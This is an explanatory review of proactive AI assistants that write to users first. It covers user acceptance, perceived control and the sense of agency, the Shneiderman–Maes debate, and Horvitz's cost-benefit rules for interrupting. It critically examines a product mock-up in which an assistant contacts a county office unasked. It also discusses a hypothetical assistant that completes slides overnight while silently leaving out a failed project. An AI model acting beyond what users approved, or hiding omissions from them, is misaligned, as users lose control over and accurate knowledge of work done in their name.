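# AI assistants that speak first: user acceptance, perceived control and the sense of agency

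## What it means for an assistant to speak first, and what control and agency mean

A proactive assistant is software that starts an exchange with its user, or acts on the user's behalf, without a request at that moment. A reactive assistant responds only when asked. AI chatbots were almost entirely reactive for years, but in the autumn of 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released assistants that also write to their users first. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction had been studying proactive assistants well before that. Much of their work concerns whether people want the help and whether they still feel in charge of what they are doing.

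For example, a sales manager has to present her company's quarterly results on Thursday. On Tuesday evening the presentation is half finished, the section on costs is empty, and two charts still show the previous quarter's numbers. She has given an assistant access to her files, and it could respond in several ways. It could stay silent, and she might or might not notice the old charts herself. It could ask whether she wants help with the presentation. It could point out the two charts and propose to update them. Or, without asking or telling her, it could update the charts, fill in the costs from the finance team's spreadsheet and leave her a finished file.

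The question about Thursday and the proposal about the charts are both offers, in which the assistant suggests help and waits for the user's answer. The question about Thursday is general, so she has to work out what the assistant could usefully do. She can answer the proposal about the charts with a yes, but only because the assistant has already read her slides and decided what is wrong with them. Finishing the file overnight is an unrequested action, meaning that the assistant does something for the user without asking first. Silence is harder to classify because she can't tell whether the assistant is reactive and speaks only when addressed, or is proactive and noticed the charts but held back.

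Companies advertise something close to this case. Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the product page for an assistant of that name, shows a mock exchange with the owner of a café business who is raising money from investors. In its morning message, the assistant says it has rebuilt the investor presentation with third-quarter figures and that two of the twelve slides need a look. The exchange doesn't show the owner asking for this. When the owner complains that slide 6 is too busy, the assistant splits it in two and asks if that is better. When the owner tells it to send the presentation to an investor, it drafts the email and asks again before sending. Researchers call this mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the user or the system may take the lead. The exchange is an advertisement, so it shows how the company would like such interactions to go.

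The words "at that moment" matter in the definition of a proactive assistant, because few assistants act with no prior request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists watching websites for apartments that fit the user's budget as one use of the company's assistants, which it calls dots. The user has presumably asked for this, but the message about a particular apartment arrives weeks later, at a time the assistant picked, so it counts as proactive. An alarm clock is not proactive, because its owner sets the hour. Sometimes the user has requested very little. In *Dots opens up*, the technology reporter Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot almost by accident and then, without typing anything more, receiving notifications about things it had noticed. Ortiz had been sceptical of such products but was won over.

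### Speaking first and autonomy

Autonomy is how much an assistant decides and does without checking with the user, whoever opened the conversation. Autonomy and speaking first can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse, partly because the new products combine them.

An assistant needs hardly any autonomy to speak first. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has a feature, in testing since October 2026, that suggests the user's next message. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a suggestion may appear in the message box after Codex has replied. The user presses Tab to accept it, can then edit it, and still has to send it, so every decision remains with the user.

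The reverse case is the AI agent of 2025, which could carry out a job of many steps, but only once somebody had given it the job. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo credited the company's ChatGPT Agent with handling tasks from start to finish, but observed that most agents "still need to be told what to do". Yet an agent told to arrange a trip might choose the airline, the hotel and the departure time, so the traveller would have decided only to travel.

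The same assistant can speak first in one task and make decisions in another. Muse, the assistant that Meta (2026) introduced in September, makes unprompted suggestions, and one of the company's examples is a menu for a dinner party. The host can ignore the menu, so Muse has spoken first without deciding anything. But when a person brings Muse a goal, it draws up a plan and moves the work forward on its own, so it may decide a good deal even though the person spoke first.

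The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. Suppose people report feeling less in charge with an assistant that acts unasked than with one that waits for instructions and follows them closely. The two assistants differ both in who starts and in who makes the decisions, so either difference could explain the result. People might have minded the assistant's decisions just as much if they had asked for help themselves. The sales manager, for example, could have received exactly the same file if she had typed "finish my presentation".

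### The assistants that write first in late 2026

OpenAI had tried the idea a year earlier with Pulse, a feed of suggestions inside ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* presented it as part of a move from answering questions towards a proactive assistant, and warned that it would sometimes make unhelpful suggestions, such as tips for a project the user had already completed.

The products of 2026 go further because they can act as well as suggest. Muse, which Meta launched in the United States, is available through its own app or WhatsApp and is free for most uses. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval. Fortune reported on 22 October that, by Mark Zuckerberg's count, over 10 million people had used it.

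OpenAI's dots followed on 29 September, at first for subscribers on its more expensive plans. A month later the company began testing a feature that lets a dot text its user unprompted with updates that may be relevant, according to OpenAI. On 2 December dots reached ChatGPT's cheaper Plus plan worldwide. One of OpenAI's examples illustrates several of the terms above. The dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's policy on matching prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It checks the price and the policy without being asked, but the refund is an offer. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot can either suggest the next step in a piece of work or complete it, so not everything a dot does has to be an offer.

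Anthropic opened Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview, with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the assistant sends a short brief each morning on the most important items across the user's connected apps, then messages the user only when something needs attention. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) presents the launch as part of a contest for a place in people's daily routines.

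Google has tested a more modest experimental app, Dreambeans, which draws on a user's email, calendar, photos and search history to compose a limited set of daily "stories" (Hutchinson, June 2026, *Google tests proactive AI guidance app*). A Google product manager who had received a delivery note for puppy treats got training tips for using them. As Hutchinson describes it, the app speaks first and recommends things. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) includes GrokBot, Copilot and a start-up's assistant called Instinct in the same wave, and says Instinct messaged its users from the outset to tell them what it could do.

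Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that the user stays in charge, and all describe some kind of check before the assistant acts. What counts as acting is less settled. Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of sensitive actions for which Muse asks first. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lets users define what a dot may do on its own. Anthropic's announcement says Duet checks before it acts on the user's behalf, whereas the product page says it waits for approval "when it matters", which is a weaker promise because it depends on a judgment about what matters. In the mock exchange with the café owner, the assistant gets approval for a $640 permit fee and then reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates. The owner doesn't request those dates in the exchange. Perhaps no owner would object, but the assistant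 has still contacted a public authority on somebody's behalf, which counts as unrequested action.

### Acceptance, control and agency

People who argue about these products tend to use "control" for several different things, and the research keeps them apart.

Acceptance is willingness to take the help and to keep using the assistant. Researchers measure it by ratings or by behaviour, which may not agree. For example, a person can give an assistant four stars and mute its notifications the same week.

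Perceived control is the user's belief that they can direct, change or stop what the system does, whether or not they ever do so. In December OpenAI added a view of background work where, Ortiz reports, users can monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing. Knowing that these controls exist could well reassure someone who never uses them. The belief can also be false, for example when a user thinks they can stop an email that the assistant has already sent.

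The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its outcome oneself. Psychologists distinguish it from the sense that one's body is one's own. If somebody lifts your limp arm, you feel that the arm is yours but not that you raised it. The sense of agency includes both a feeling and a judgement. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective, like that of a person typing an email. The judgement of agency is the conclusion "I caused that", which a person reaches on reflection. Researchers assess the judgement by asking people, and the feeling indirectly, for example through intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. The Codex feature shows how the feeling and the judgement might differ. When someone presses Tab and a sentence appears at once, it may well feel like their own doing, but if asked who wrote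 the sentence, they may say that the software did.

Actual agency is how far the user's own goals and choices determine what happens, whatever the user feels. A rough test is whether the outcome would have changed accordingly if the user had wanted something else. If so, they had a good deal of actual agency over it, and if not, they had little.

The sales manager's acceptance, perceived control and judgement of agency can all be high even when her wishes have no effect on the point that matters most to her. Suppose the assistant offers her three versions of the missing section on costs. She picks the middle one, rewrites its title and moves a slide. She is pleased with the help, she knows she could have thrown all three versions away, and if a colleague asked, she would say she had put the section together. But every version leaves out an expensive warehouse project that failed, because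 the assistant had classed it as a one-off. She did not know about the omission, and would have opened with the warehouse if she had.

The reverse can also happen. Before going to bed, she might write a page of exact instructions, with the figures to use, the order of the slides and the bad news to admit, and wake up to a presentation that follows them. She may feel little connection with it because she made none of the slides, even though her goals determined nearly everything in it. Acceptance can also be low when control is complete. She might have every setting where she wants it and still find the assistant's offers a nuisance and turn it off.

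### What people disagree about

The oldest dispute is over who should start. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes were already arguing over whether software should wait for its user's commands. The case for letting the assistant start now rests largely on the trouble people have in asking. Siegler writes of a "blank page" problem, in which many people do not know where to begin. He also notes that these assistants can do so much that a person may be overwhelmed and ask for nothing. Another obstacle is vague intent, which means wanting something to change without being able to say what one wants instead. The sales manager, for example, may sense that her presentation is dull but have no request to make. Some obstacles are simply practical. Google Research's *Sensible Agent*, a project on assistants in augmented-reality glasses, starts from the observation that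 spoken commands can be awkward in company and taxing when time is short.

People may not accept being addressed first by an assistant, and even enthusiasts are wary. Siegler thinks Muse and dots strike the balance well, but expects an assistant that is too forward, or that shows too plainly how much it knows, to drive users away. Hutchinson found the idea of Dreambeans a little intrusive and maybe a little creepy. When Pulse appeared, Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* asked how often anyone wants a language model to contact them unprompted. A less obvious worry is what psychologists call self-threat, the experience of harm to one's positive view of oneself, for example as a competent person. An offer to fix somebody's charts could cause it by implying that the charts need fixing.

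When an assistant acts without being asked, it may weaken the user's sense of having done the work. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, says the real value of a dot lies in delivering finished work before the user has thought to ask for it, as though the user had completed it personally. A heading on the same page promises that control always stays with the user. This is marketing, but the idea is not absurd, and some experiments have found that people report more agency when the AI leads. By starting first, an assistant may give a person with a vague intent something definite to accept, reject or alter.

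If that is right, the last disagreement, about how far anyone should trust these feelings, is harder to settle. A designer who wants users to feel in control can give them real choices or three versions of a slide that all omit the warehouse. Users might answer a questionnaire about how they felt the same way in both cases.

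## Should the user or the assistant make the first move?

Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated this question at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman headed the human–computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Maes led a group at the MIT Media Lab that built what she called software agents. Researchers still cite their positions from the published transcript, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). UIST, a conference on interface technology, scheduled them to debate again on 4 November 2026. In their announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (UIST, 2026), the organisers declare no winner so far. Most software is still based on visible controls that people operate themselves, while many of Maes's agents came into use under other names, such as recommender systems.

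### Shneiderman's case for the user

Shneiderman wanted people to understand what is on the screen, predict what the system will do, feel in control of it and take responsibility for the result. He proposed to achieve this through direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it, as when they drag a file into a folder. Because each step is small and its effect shows within about a tenth of a second, people learn what each action does. They can then predict the effect of their next action, which makes it fair to hold them responsible for it and lets them feel that they did the job themselves.

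He told the audience that responsibility would be the central issue. He complained that newspapers already blamed computers for failures that programmers or operators had caused, and said that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents would make this worse. Maes replied that people should answer for their agents because they have delegated tasks to them, and that she saw nothing special about agents in this respect. Two years earlier, in *Intelligent Software*, she had listed responsibility among the questions still to be answered. Her reply works well when somebody has given an order, but less well when an agent acts without being asked, because the user may have agreed only to some general arrangement months before, and it is hard to say exactly what they delegated.

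Shneiderman also made his view the seventh of his eight "golden rules" of interface design, a list that dates from 1985. An earlier wording of the rule was "support an internal locus of control". Psychologists use "locus of control" to mean where a person believes the causes of events lie. People with an internal locus believe that what happens depends mainly on their own actions, while people with an external one attribute it to luck or to others. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, treats the rule as early recognition that designers should care about the sense of agency.

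*The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, from the University of Maryland, now words the rule as "Keep users in control". It explains that experienced users want to feel in charge of the interface and dislike surprises, and that they are annoyed by tedious data entry and by trouble in finding information or getting the result they want. Those annoyances could support a proactive assistant, since the sales manager who has an empty section on costs and can't find the finance team's figures isn't much in control of her presentation. The rule also concerns how people feel, so it leaves open whether they could feel just as much in charge of something an assistant began. Moore cites a flight-simulator experiment in which more automation lowered the sense of agency, but the experiment varied the level of automation, not who spoke first.

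In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman wrote that when software changes something unexpectedly, the user has to stop and work out what happened. They may then become anxious because they can't tell what the software will change next or how to get back to where they were. Shneiderman granted that asking the user before making a change would help, but thought the question itself could still break their concentration and annoy them.

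Shneiderman's paper discusses EAGER, an early proactive assistant by Allen Cypher. It watched people working in HyperCard, an Apple program for building linked screens of information. When it recognised two similar sequences of actions, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to carry out the remaining repetitions. Cypher tested it with seven people, and Shneiderman found the results on two tasks encouraging, but he noted that the approach had proved hard to extend to other work. He generally doubted that software could work out what people intended, and he expected users to lose trust quickly if it was even occasionally wrong. Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office, was a better-known failure. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes it as an overzealous design whose interface led users to expect more than its AI could do.

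Some of this has dated. Clippy failed at least partly because it guessed badly, and language models guess much better. Shneiderman also told the 1997 audience that natural-language interaction had not been a success, and named several products that had disappeared, but people now type vague requests into chatbots all day and get useful answers. I think his point about prediction still holds. The cat could only repeat the steps it had just seen, so anyone who accepted its offer knew roughly what would follow. An assistant with access to email, files and payments can do far more, so its user has more to predict.

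### What the assistant has to see

An assistant has to watch its user to know the right moment to speak, as Maes acknowledged. Letizia, an agent from her group, followed everything a person read on the web and looked ahead through the links for pages that might interest them. Another, Yenta, extracted keywords from its users' email and files to introduce people who shared an unusual interest. In her 1995 article, Maes asked how anyone could ensure that an agent would keep all the personal information it gathered private.

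Users may object to how much a proactive assistant reads, even if it rarely interrupts them. An assistant that sends one message a week may have read all of that week's mail to choose it. When people ask an assistant a question, they decide each time what to reveal, but when they connect their inbox, they decide only once, before they know what mail will arrive.

Not every proactive assistant has to monitor the user all the time. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students an assistant called PITCH for two weeks. It started a conversation every morning about the day's plans and another every evening about how they had gone. To do this, it needed the time of day and what the student had said that morning. The students took up suggestions they found useful and corrected the assistant's wrong assumptions. The researchers also found that PITCH could be rigid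 and took its turn too early in the conversation. They did not compare it with a better-informed version, so it is unclear whether more monitoring would have fixed these problems.

An assistant can also monitor something narrow, such as the price of a single television, and then it needs to know very little about its user. The argument about surveillance therefore applies mainly to assistants that are supposed to catch anything that might matter, wherever it turns up. The products of late 2026 promise something close to that.

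### Maes's case for the assistant

For Maes, a software agent differs from ordinary software because it knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. She thought people would need such software because computing had changed. In the 1970s, everything on a computer stayed where its user had put it. By 1997, computers were connected to a vast network that changed continuously. Most new users had no training (she observed that many couldn't program their video recorders), and they had more and more to keep track of.

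Maes argued that when the load gets high enough, people have to delegate, as professors do to their students. She did not think a better interface would remove that need. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't fix it, because she would rather spend her time on something else. She accepted that she would therefore never learn about cars and would give up control over the details of the repair.

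The car example supports giving an assistant autonomy but gives little support for letting it speak first, because it is the driver who takes the car to the mechanic. Kasbah, another of Maes's systems, worked the same way. A student who wanted to sell a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. The agent then negotiated by itself, but the student had made the first move. People who have too much to do could delegate in this way to an assistant that acts only when asked.

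Maes had another argument that does bear on who should start. In a 1994 article, partly preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, she wrote that direct manipulation requires users to start every task and also "to monitor all events". A person can't ask for help with an event she hasn't noticed. If she hands the noticing over to an agent, it has to be able to speak first to tell her what it has noticed. This seems to me the strongest part of Maes's case, and it requires very little autonomy, because the agent need only send a message.

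Most of Maes's examples from 1997 were tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending a web page that turns out to be dull. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she had chosen such tasks deliberately. She believed it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Her argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to an assistant that emails investors or writes to a county office. Maes is still optimistic about agents, but in an interview with Rogers for the WIRED article *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she called some of the engineers now building them "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact.

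Both debaters made concessions. Maes insisted that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, that people must be able to bypass them, and that users should never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software might adapt out of sight as long as the part people operate stayed predictable, much as a car engine adjusts to the temperature while the driver just turns a key. Two years later, Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed coupling automated services with direct manipulation.

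Shneiderman had shown FilmFinder, which displayed some 1,500 films as coloured points on a chart of year against popularity, with sliders for narrowing them down. Maes suggested adding an agent that would learn a person's tastes and highlight promising areas of the chart, while the user still did all the choosing. But she added that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and have a film suggested to them, which sliders can't do.

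### What people cannot ask for

The other main argument for letting the assistant start predates the debate and comes from library and information science. Search systems of the early 1980s looked for the document that best matched the user's query. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) objected that a document sets out what its author knows, while a query comes from someone who doesn't know something, so there is no good reason to expect the two to look alike. They called the user's condition an anomalous state of knowledge. The person recognises that what they know is inadequate for the problem, but generally can't specify what would put it right.

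The researchers' remedy was to ask people about their problem and let the system work out what information would help. In a design study, they interviewed users, turned each person's account into a network of associated words, and classified the gaps that the networks seemed to show. They judged ordinary matching to be the natural approach for the gaps of only two of the 35 people. The sample is small and the judgement was their own, but the result is lopsided enough to take seriously.

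It isn't evidence for a proactive assistant, though, because every one of those people knew that something was missing. Belkin and his colleagues wanted a better conversation after the user had come to the system, with several rounds in which both could revise their picture of the problem. A reactive chatbot can now provide much of this. Someone can type three rambling paragraphs about a dispute with a landlord without asking a question, and the chatbot can ask what the lease says.

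Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, extend the argument to people who don't know that anything is missing. They sort what a person knows into four states. Known knowns need no help, and known unknowns can become questions. Unknown knowns are things a person grasps but hasn't put into words, which a good conversation may draw out. Unknown unknowns are gaps the person isn't aware of, so no query will mention them. For example, the sales manager can't ask why the failed warehouse project is missing from her slides if she hasn't noticed that it is. Kaur, Lyu and Shah argue that proactivity is necessary in such cases, not just a way to save time.

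The position paper by Kaur and colleagues reports no experiment and does not endorse existing proactive assistants. Most of these assistants use a person's past behavior to predict what that person will want. Maes's example was an agent that notices somebody reading about scuba diving and suggests more pages on the subject. The suggestions may be welcome, but they are unlikely to reveal a gap the diver has never considered. Kaur and colleagues reviewed the main families of existing systems and judged that none fully supports unknown unknowns, and that only those that clarify a request through dialogue offer even partial support.

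A system that only answers can still help with what the user doesn't know to ask, as long as the user asks about something nearby. A patient may see a doctor about a sore knee and leave with a referral for a mole on the same leg. Similarly, if the sales manager asks a reactive assistant to check her spelling, it could mention that two of the charts are out of date. But a reactive assistant can't help people who never come to it, just as the doctor can't help a patient who has a mole but no sore knee and so never makes an appointment.

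Shneiderman's own answer was to put all the data on the screen and let people look. He showed a display of about 4,700 cases from Maryland's juvenile justice department, plotted by the young person's age and the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. His team at first mistook some odd lines of points for a bug. Clicking on them revealed a group of young people whom the police had brought in on one day for narcotics possession, and whose plans officials had processed together. The team found this pattern without asking about drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person can spot in a tenth of a second.

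His position is also far from a defence of today's reactive chatbots. He wanted thousands of items in view so that people could "see all of the possibilities". A chatbot's empty text box shows none, which creates the "blank page" problem that Siegler described. An assistant that waits therefore favours people who already know what it can do and how to ask for it. In 1995 Maes predicted that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few then had. If agents speak only when spoken to, they may mainly benefit people who are already used to giving instructions.

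The box could display some options, but an assistant that can do thousands of things can't list them all, and Maes had warned that designers could not keep adding sliders and buttons forever. A person or a program therefore has to choose the five or six suggestions that appear. If the program chooses them to suit the user, it has in effect made a small first move, although one far less intrusive than an unprompted message at breakfast.

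Kaur and colleagues themselves warn that proactivity without constraints can misdirect attention, overwhelm people or do damage. They borrow a model from research on employee initiative. The model has a core of prescribed duties where improvising is risky, a surrounding zone where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected, and an outer edge beyond which initiative becomes overreach. Software mostly doesn't learn where that edge is the way employees do, from colleagues' reactions and from being held to account. They would therefore tie how much an assistant does to how well it understands the situation, and keep its interventions reversible when that understanding is weak.

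They add that acting early can destroy the evidence of a mistake. In the warehouse example, an assistant that tells the sales manager "your costs section doesn't mention the warehouse" tells her something she didn't know. If it instead writes the section overnight and leaves the warehouse out, she doesn't know about the omission, and the finished slides give her less reason to check than the empty section did. Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in their *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* that even a correct remark can do harm by pulling someone away from what they were trying to do.

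### Where the two views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, which no experiment will settle. A person may prefer to do a job unaided, or not want software reading their mail, however much time it would save. Shneiderman's aims have changed little. The abstract of his March 2026 talk, in CHIIR's *Keynote Speakers* (2026), calls for "supertools" that strengthen people's belief in their own abilities and make it clear who is responsible. But the two sides also disagree about facts.

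Maes expected software agents to learn what somebody wants by watching them, but Shneiderman doubted that they could. Whether agents can do this well enough to make the first move must depend partly on the task and on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so success at recommending films is weak evidence that they would handle refunds well.

They also disagree about how much useful help goes unrequested. A proactive assistant would have little to do if people would ask for nearly everything they need once they had a clear display, or a chatbot that volunteered a little more in its answers, but the case for speaking first is strong if many problems stay hidden until somebody else points them out. Finding out would require counting the times people fail to ask for help they would have welcomed, which an assistant's logs don't record.

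Shneiderman thought that even a polite question could do harm by interrupting, and an unrequested offer of help may also cause self-threat. Defenders of proactive assistants have to show that the help people would otherwise miss outweighs these harms.

Shneiderman believed that people gain confidence and mastery because they are "the initiators of action", feel in control and get predictable responses from the system. These conditions always occurred together in the interfaces he built, so we can't tell from them which one matters. A proactive assistant could separate them by opening the exchange and then responding predictably to every choice the user makes. If people need to start a task to feel that it is theirs, such an assistant should weaken their sense of agency however predictably it responds afterwards. But in an experiment with people whose intent was vague, participants felt more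 agency when the AI led.

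## Deciding case by case when an assistant should speak

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted software to decide each time whether to make the first move or leave it to the user. It would weigh the value of its help to the user at that moment against the harm an interruption or a mistake would do. An assistant that notices old numbers in the sales manager's charts might offer to update them on a quiet evening, but might wait if she is on the phone to an angry customer.

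Horvitz blamed the failures of earlier agents on bad guesses about what people wanted, too little thought about benefits and drawbacks, poor timing, and too few chances for people to steer the software or correct its work. His twelve principles of 1999 address these faults. An automated service should improve on what people can already do with visible controls. The software should treat the user's goal as uncertain, take account of where their attention is, and ask when it is unsure and the answer matters. If it can't tell exactly what someone wants, it should do less but get that part right. People should be able to start or dismiss it easily and change whatever it produces, and a wrong guess should cause them little trouble. The remaining principles cover polite behavior, remembering recent exchanges and continuing to learn from the user.

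He tested these ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If it couldn't work out a day and time, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user didn't answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, though it waited longer if it detected a "hmmm".

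### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

LookOut grew out of several years' work on Lumière, a project that began in 1993. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), in *The Lumière Project*, describe a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI. People did tasks in Excel, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them. The help came from experts in another room, who could see the screen and type advice but did not know what the tasks were.

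The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice wasted people's time, because they read it carefully even though they knew the system was experimental, and they often began trying out the features it mentioned. Early on, the experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more of the same. An assistant that counts every click on a suggestion as a success could easily make the same mistake. With practice, the experts offered advice more sparingly, broke it into small steps and attached conditions to it.

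The Excel prototype replaced the experts with a Bayesian model, a network of probabilities that the software revised as the user worked. Searching through several menus, undoing an action or suddenly pausing raised the estimated probability that the user would welcome help, although people also pause because they are distracted. When the probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window offered help. The window contained a slider, which the team called a "volume control", for moving the threshold, and it closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it.

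In January 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of Lumiere as the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was Clippy. Microsoft left out the part that judged when to speak, so the public's dislike of the Office Assistant doesn't show that people dislike case-by-case judgment. According to *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account of the work, the Bayesian models ran only when users asked for help. A separate, fairly simple set of rules made the character appear with tips. When Horvitz's group heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people.

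Horvitz has an obvious interest in this account, but the 1998 paper had already recorded the omission. Clippy is therefore evidence against using simple rules to decide when to interrupt people, but it is little evidence about whether weighing benefits and drawbacks would have worked. Office users never got the version with the slider, so nobody knows whether they would have liked it better.

### The calculation

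The sales manager may have forgotten to update her two old charts, or she may have kept them for comparison. The probability that she wants to update them, given everything the assistant has seen, is p. The assistant can stay silent, ask, or update the charts itself, and each choice may suit her or not, so there are six possible outcomes. Each outcome gets a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for her. The numbers below are invented.

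| Option | She wants the update | She does not want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p |
| Asking | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Acting | 1 | 0.3 | 1p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7p |

Silence is perfect if she wants the charts left alone and bad if she ends up presenting old figures. Asking interrupts her either way, so it never scores 1, but it never does much harm. Acting is ideal when the guess is right, but when it is wrong, she has to notice the change and undo it.

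The assistant should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Silence and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.33. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.3 + 0.7p, which gives p = 0.67. So the assistant should stay silent when p is below 0.33, act when it is above 0.67 and ask in between. At p = 0.5, for example, the expected utility is 0.6 for silence, 0.65 for acting and 0.75 for asking.

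If the assistant couldn't ask, there would be a single threshold, where silence and acting are equally good:

p* = harm of an unwanted action ÷ (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

Here the harm is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the benefit is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so p* is 0.7 ÷ 1.5, or 0.47. The worse a mistake would be, the surer the assistant has to be before acting, even when it can ask first. If the presentation would go straight to investors, so that a mistaken update scores 0 instead of 0.3, the assistant has to be 78% sure before it acts without asking. Maes's preference for tasks where mistakes do little harm fits this reasoning.

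The utilities change with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while someone in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers it. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

All this works only if p is about right. If the assistant puts p at 0.7 when the true value is 0.5, it will change the charts when it should have asked. *PRISM*, a system Fu, Tan and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept it. The second matters because the sales manager might need help with her charts but not want it from software. On a standard set of test cases, *PRISM* produced about 23% fewer false alarms than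 strong earlier methods and scored 20% higher on a combined measure of catching real needs and avoiding false alarms.

### What an interruption costs

In the example, a question counts as a loss of 0.2 for the sales manager even when she welcomes it. Researchers in the early 2000s measured real losses of this kind by interrupting people at different moments.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short tasks, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. Every so often, a window covered the screen with another task, either choosing a headline for a news story or making a decision about some shares. The window appeared about halfway through a task for half the participants and between tasks for the others, when, in theory, people have finished thinking about one task and not yet started on the next.

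People interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer on it than on similar tasks they did undisturbed. Interruptions between tasks caused no detectable slowing. Being interrupted mid-task was also 64% more annoying on average, and anxiety over the session rose by about 12 points on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 6 points in the group interrupted between tasks. Participants had to deal with each interruption immediately, so these were more disruptive than most messages from an assistant, but both groups got the same interruptions and only the timing differed.

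The errors are a bigger problem for Horvitz's calculation. People interrupted midway made about twice as many mistakes as the other group, roughly two in ten tasks instead of one, but they made no more on the interrupted tasks than on the rest. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were holding some attention back in case another interruption came. If so, an assistant that might speak at any moment can do harm even while it is silent, and a calculation that weighs each message separately will underestimate the total harm.

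In a smaller experiment, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, looked for good moments to interrupt people during longer tasks. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer work and mark where one step ended and the next began, then treated the points many people agreed on as the best moments to interrupt. Sixteen students then edited a document, summarised a video and searched the web while news items popped up. The students found interruptions at the predicted best moments less annoying and frustrating than those at the worst ones, and rated the software 43% higher for respecting their task. The timing had no detectable effect on how long the work took, so a designer who measured only speed would have missed these differences.

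A moment can also be bad for an interruption because of what the person still has to remember. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people searching for something were more likely to forget what they were looking for if an instant message arrived early in the search rather than late.

Turning off all notifications, as these results might suggest, would let people look for news when it suits them, but they would have to put more effort into staying informed (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2010). Maes had also argued that silence has drawbacks. A short delay may be a better compromise. LookOut's users preferred to read a message for some seconds before accepting help with it, and longer for longer messages, so the program learned how long to wait before offering help.

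The assistant can also wait for a better moment to ask. When p = 0.5, as before, asking now is worth 0.75. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the sales manager will take a break in the next ten minutes, when the question would disturb her less and be worth 0.85. There is a 20% chance that she will send the file first, and that outcome is worth 0.6, the same as staying silent. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is more than 0.75, so the assistant should wait.

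### Choosing the moment in 2026

Language models have made assistants far more capable since these experiments, but nobody has worked out a good way to teach them when to speak. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) surveys the research around Horvitz's rule that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. According to the survey, this research comes from two groups who hardly cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, one group worked out how to calculate the harm of interruptions rigorously, but lacked software that could help much. The other group has had capable software since 2024, but has rediscovered only parts of the calculation, such as a penalty for false alarms or an allowance for mental load.

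*Time and Space* (2026) proposes a design for personal agents that sends reminders when a deadline is near, the matter is still open and the expected value of acting outweighs the disruption to the user. But it leaves whoever builds the system to define that value and disruption.

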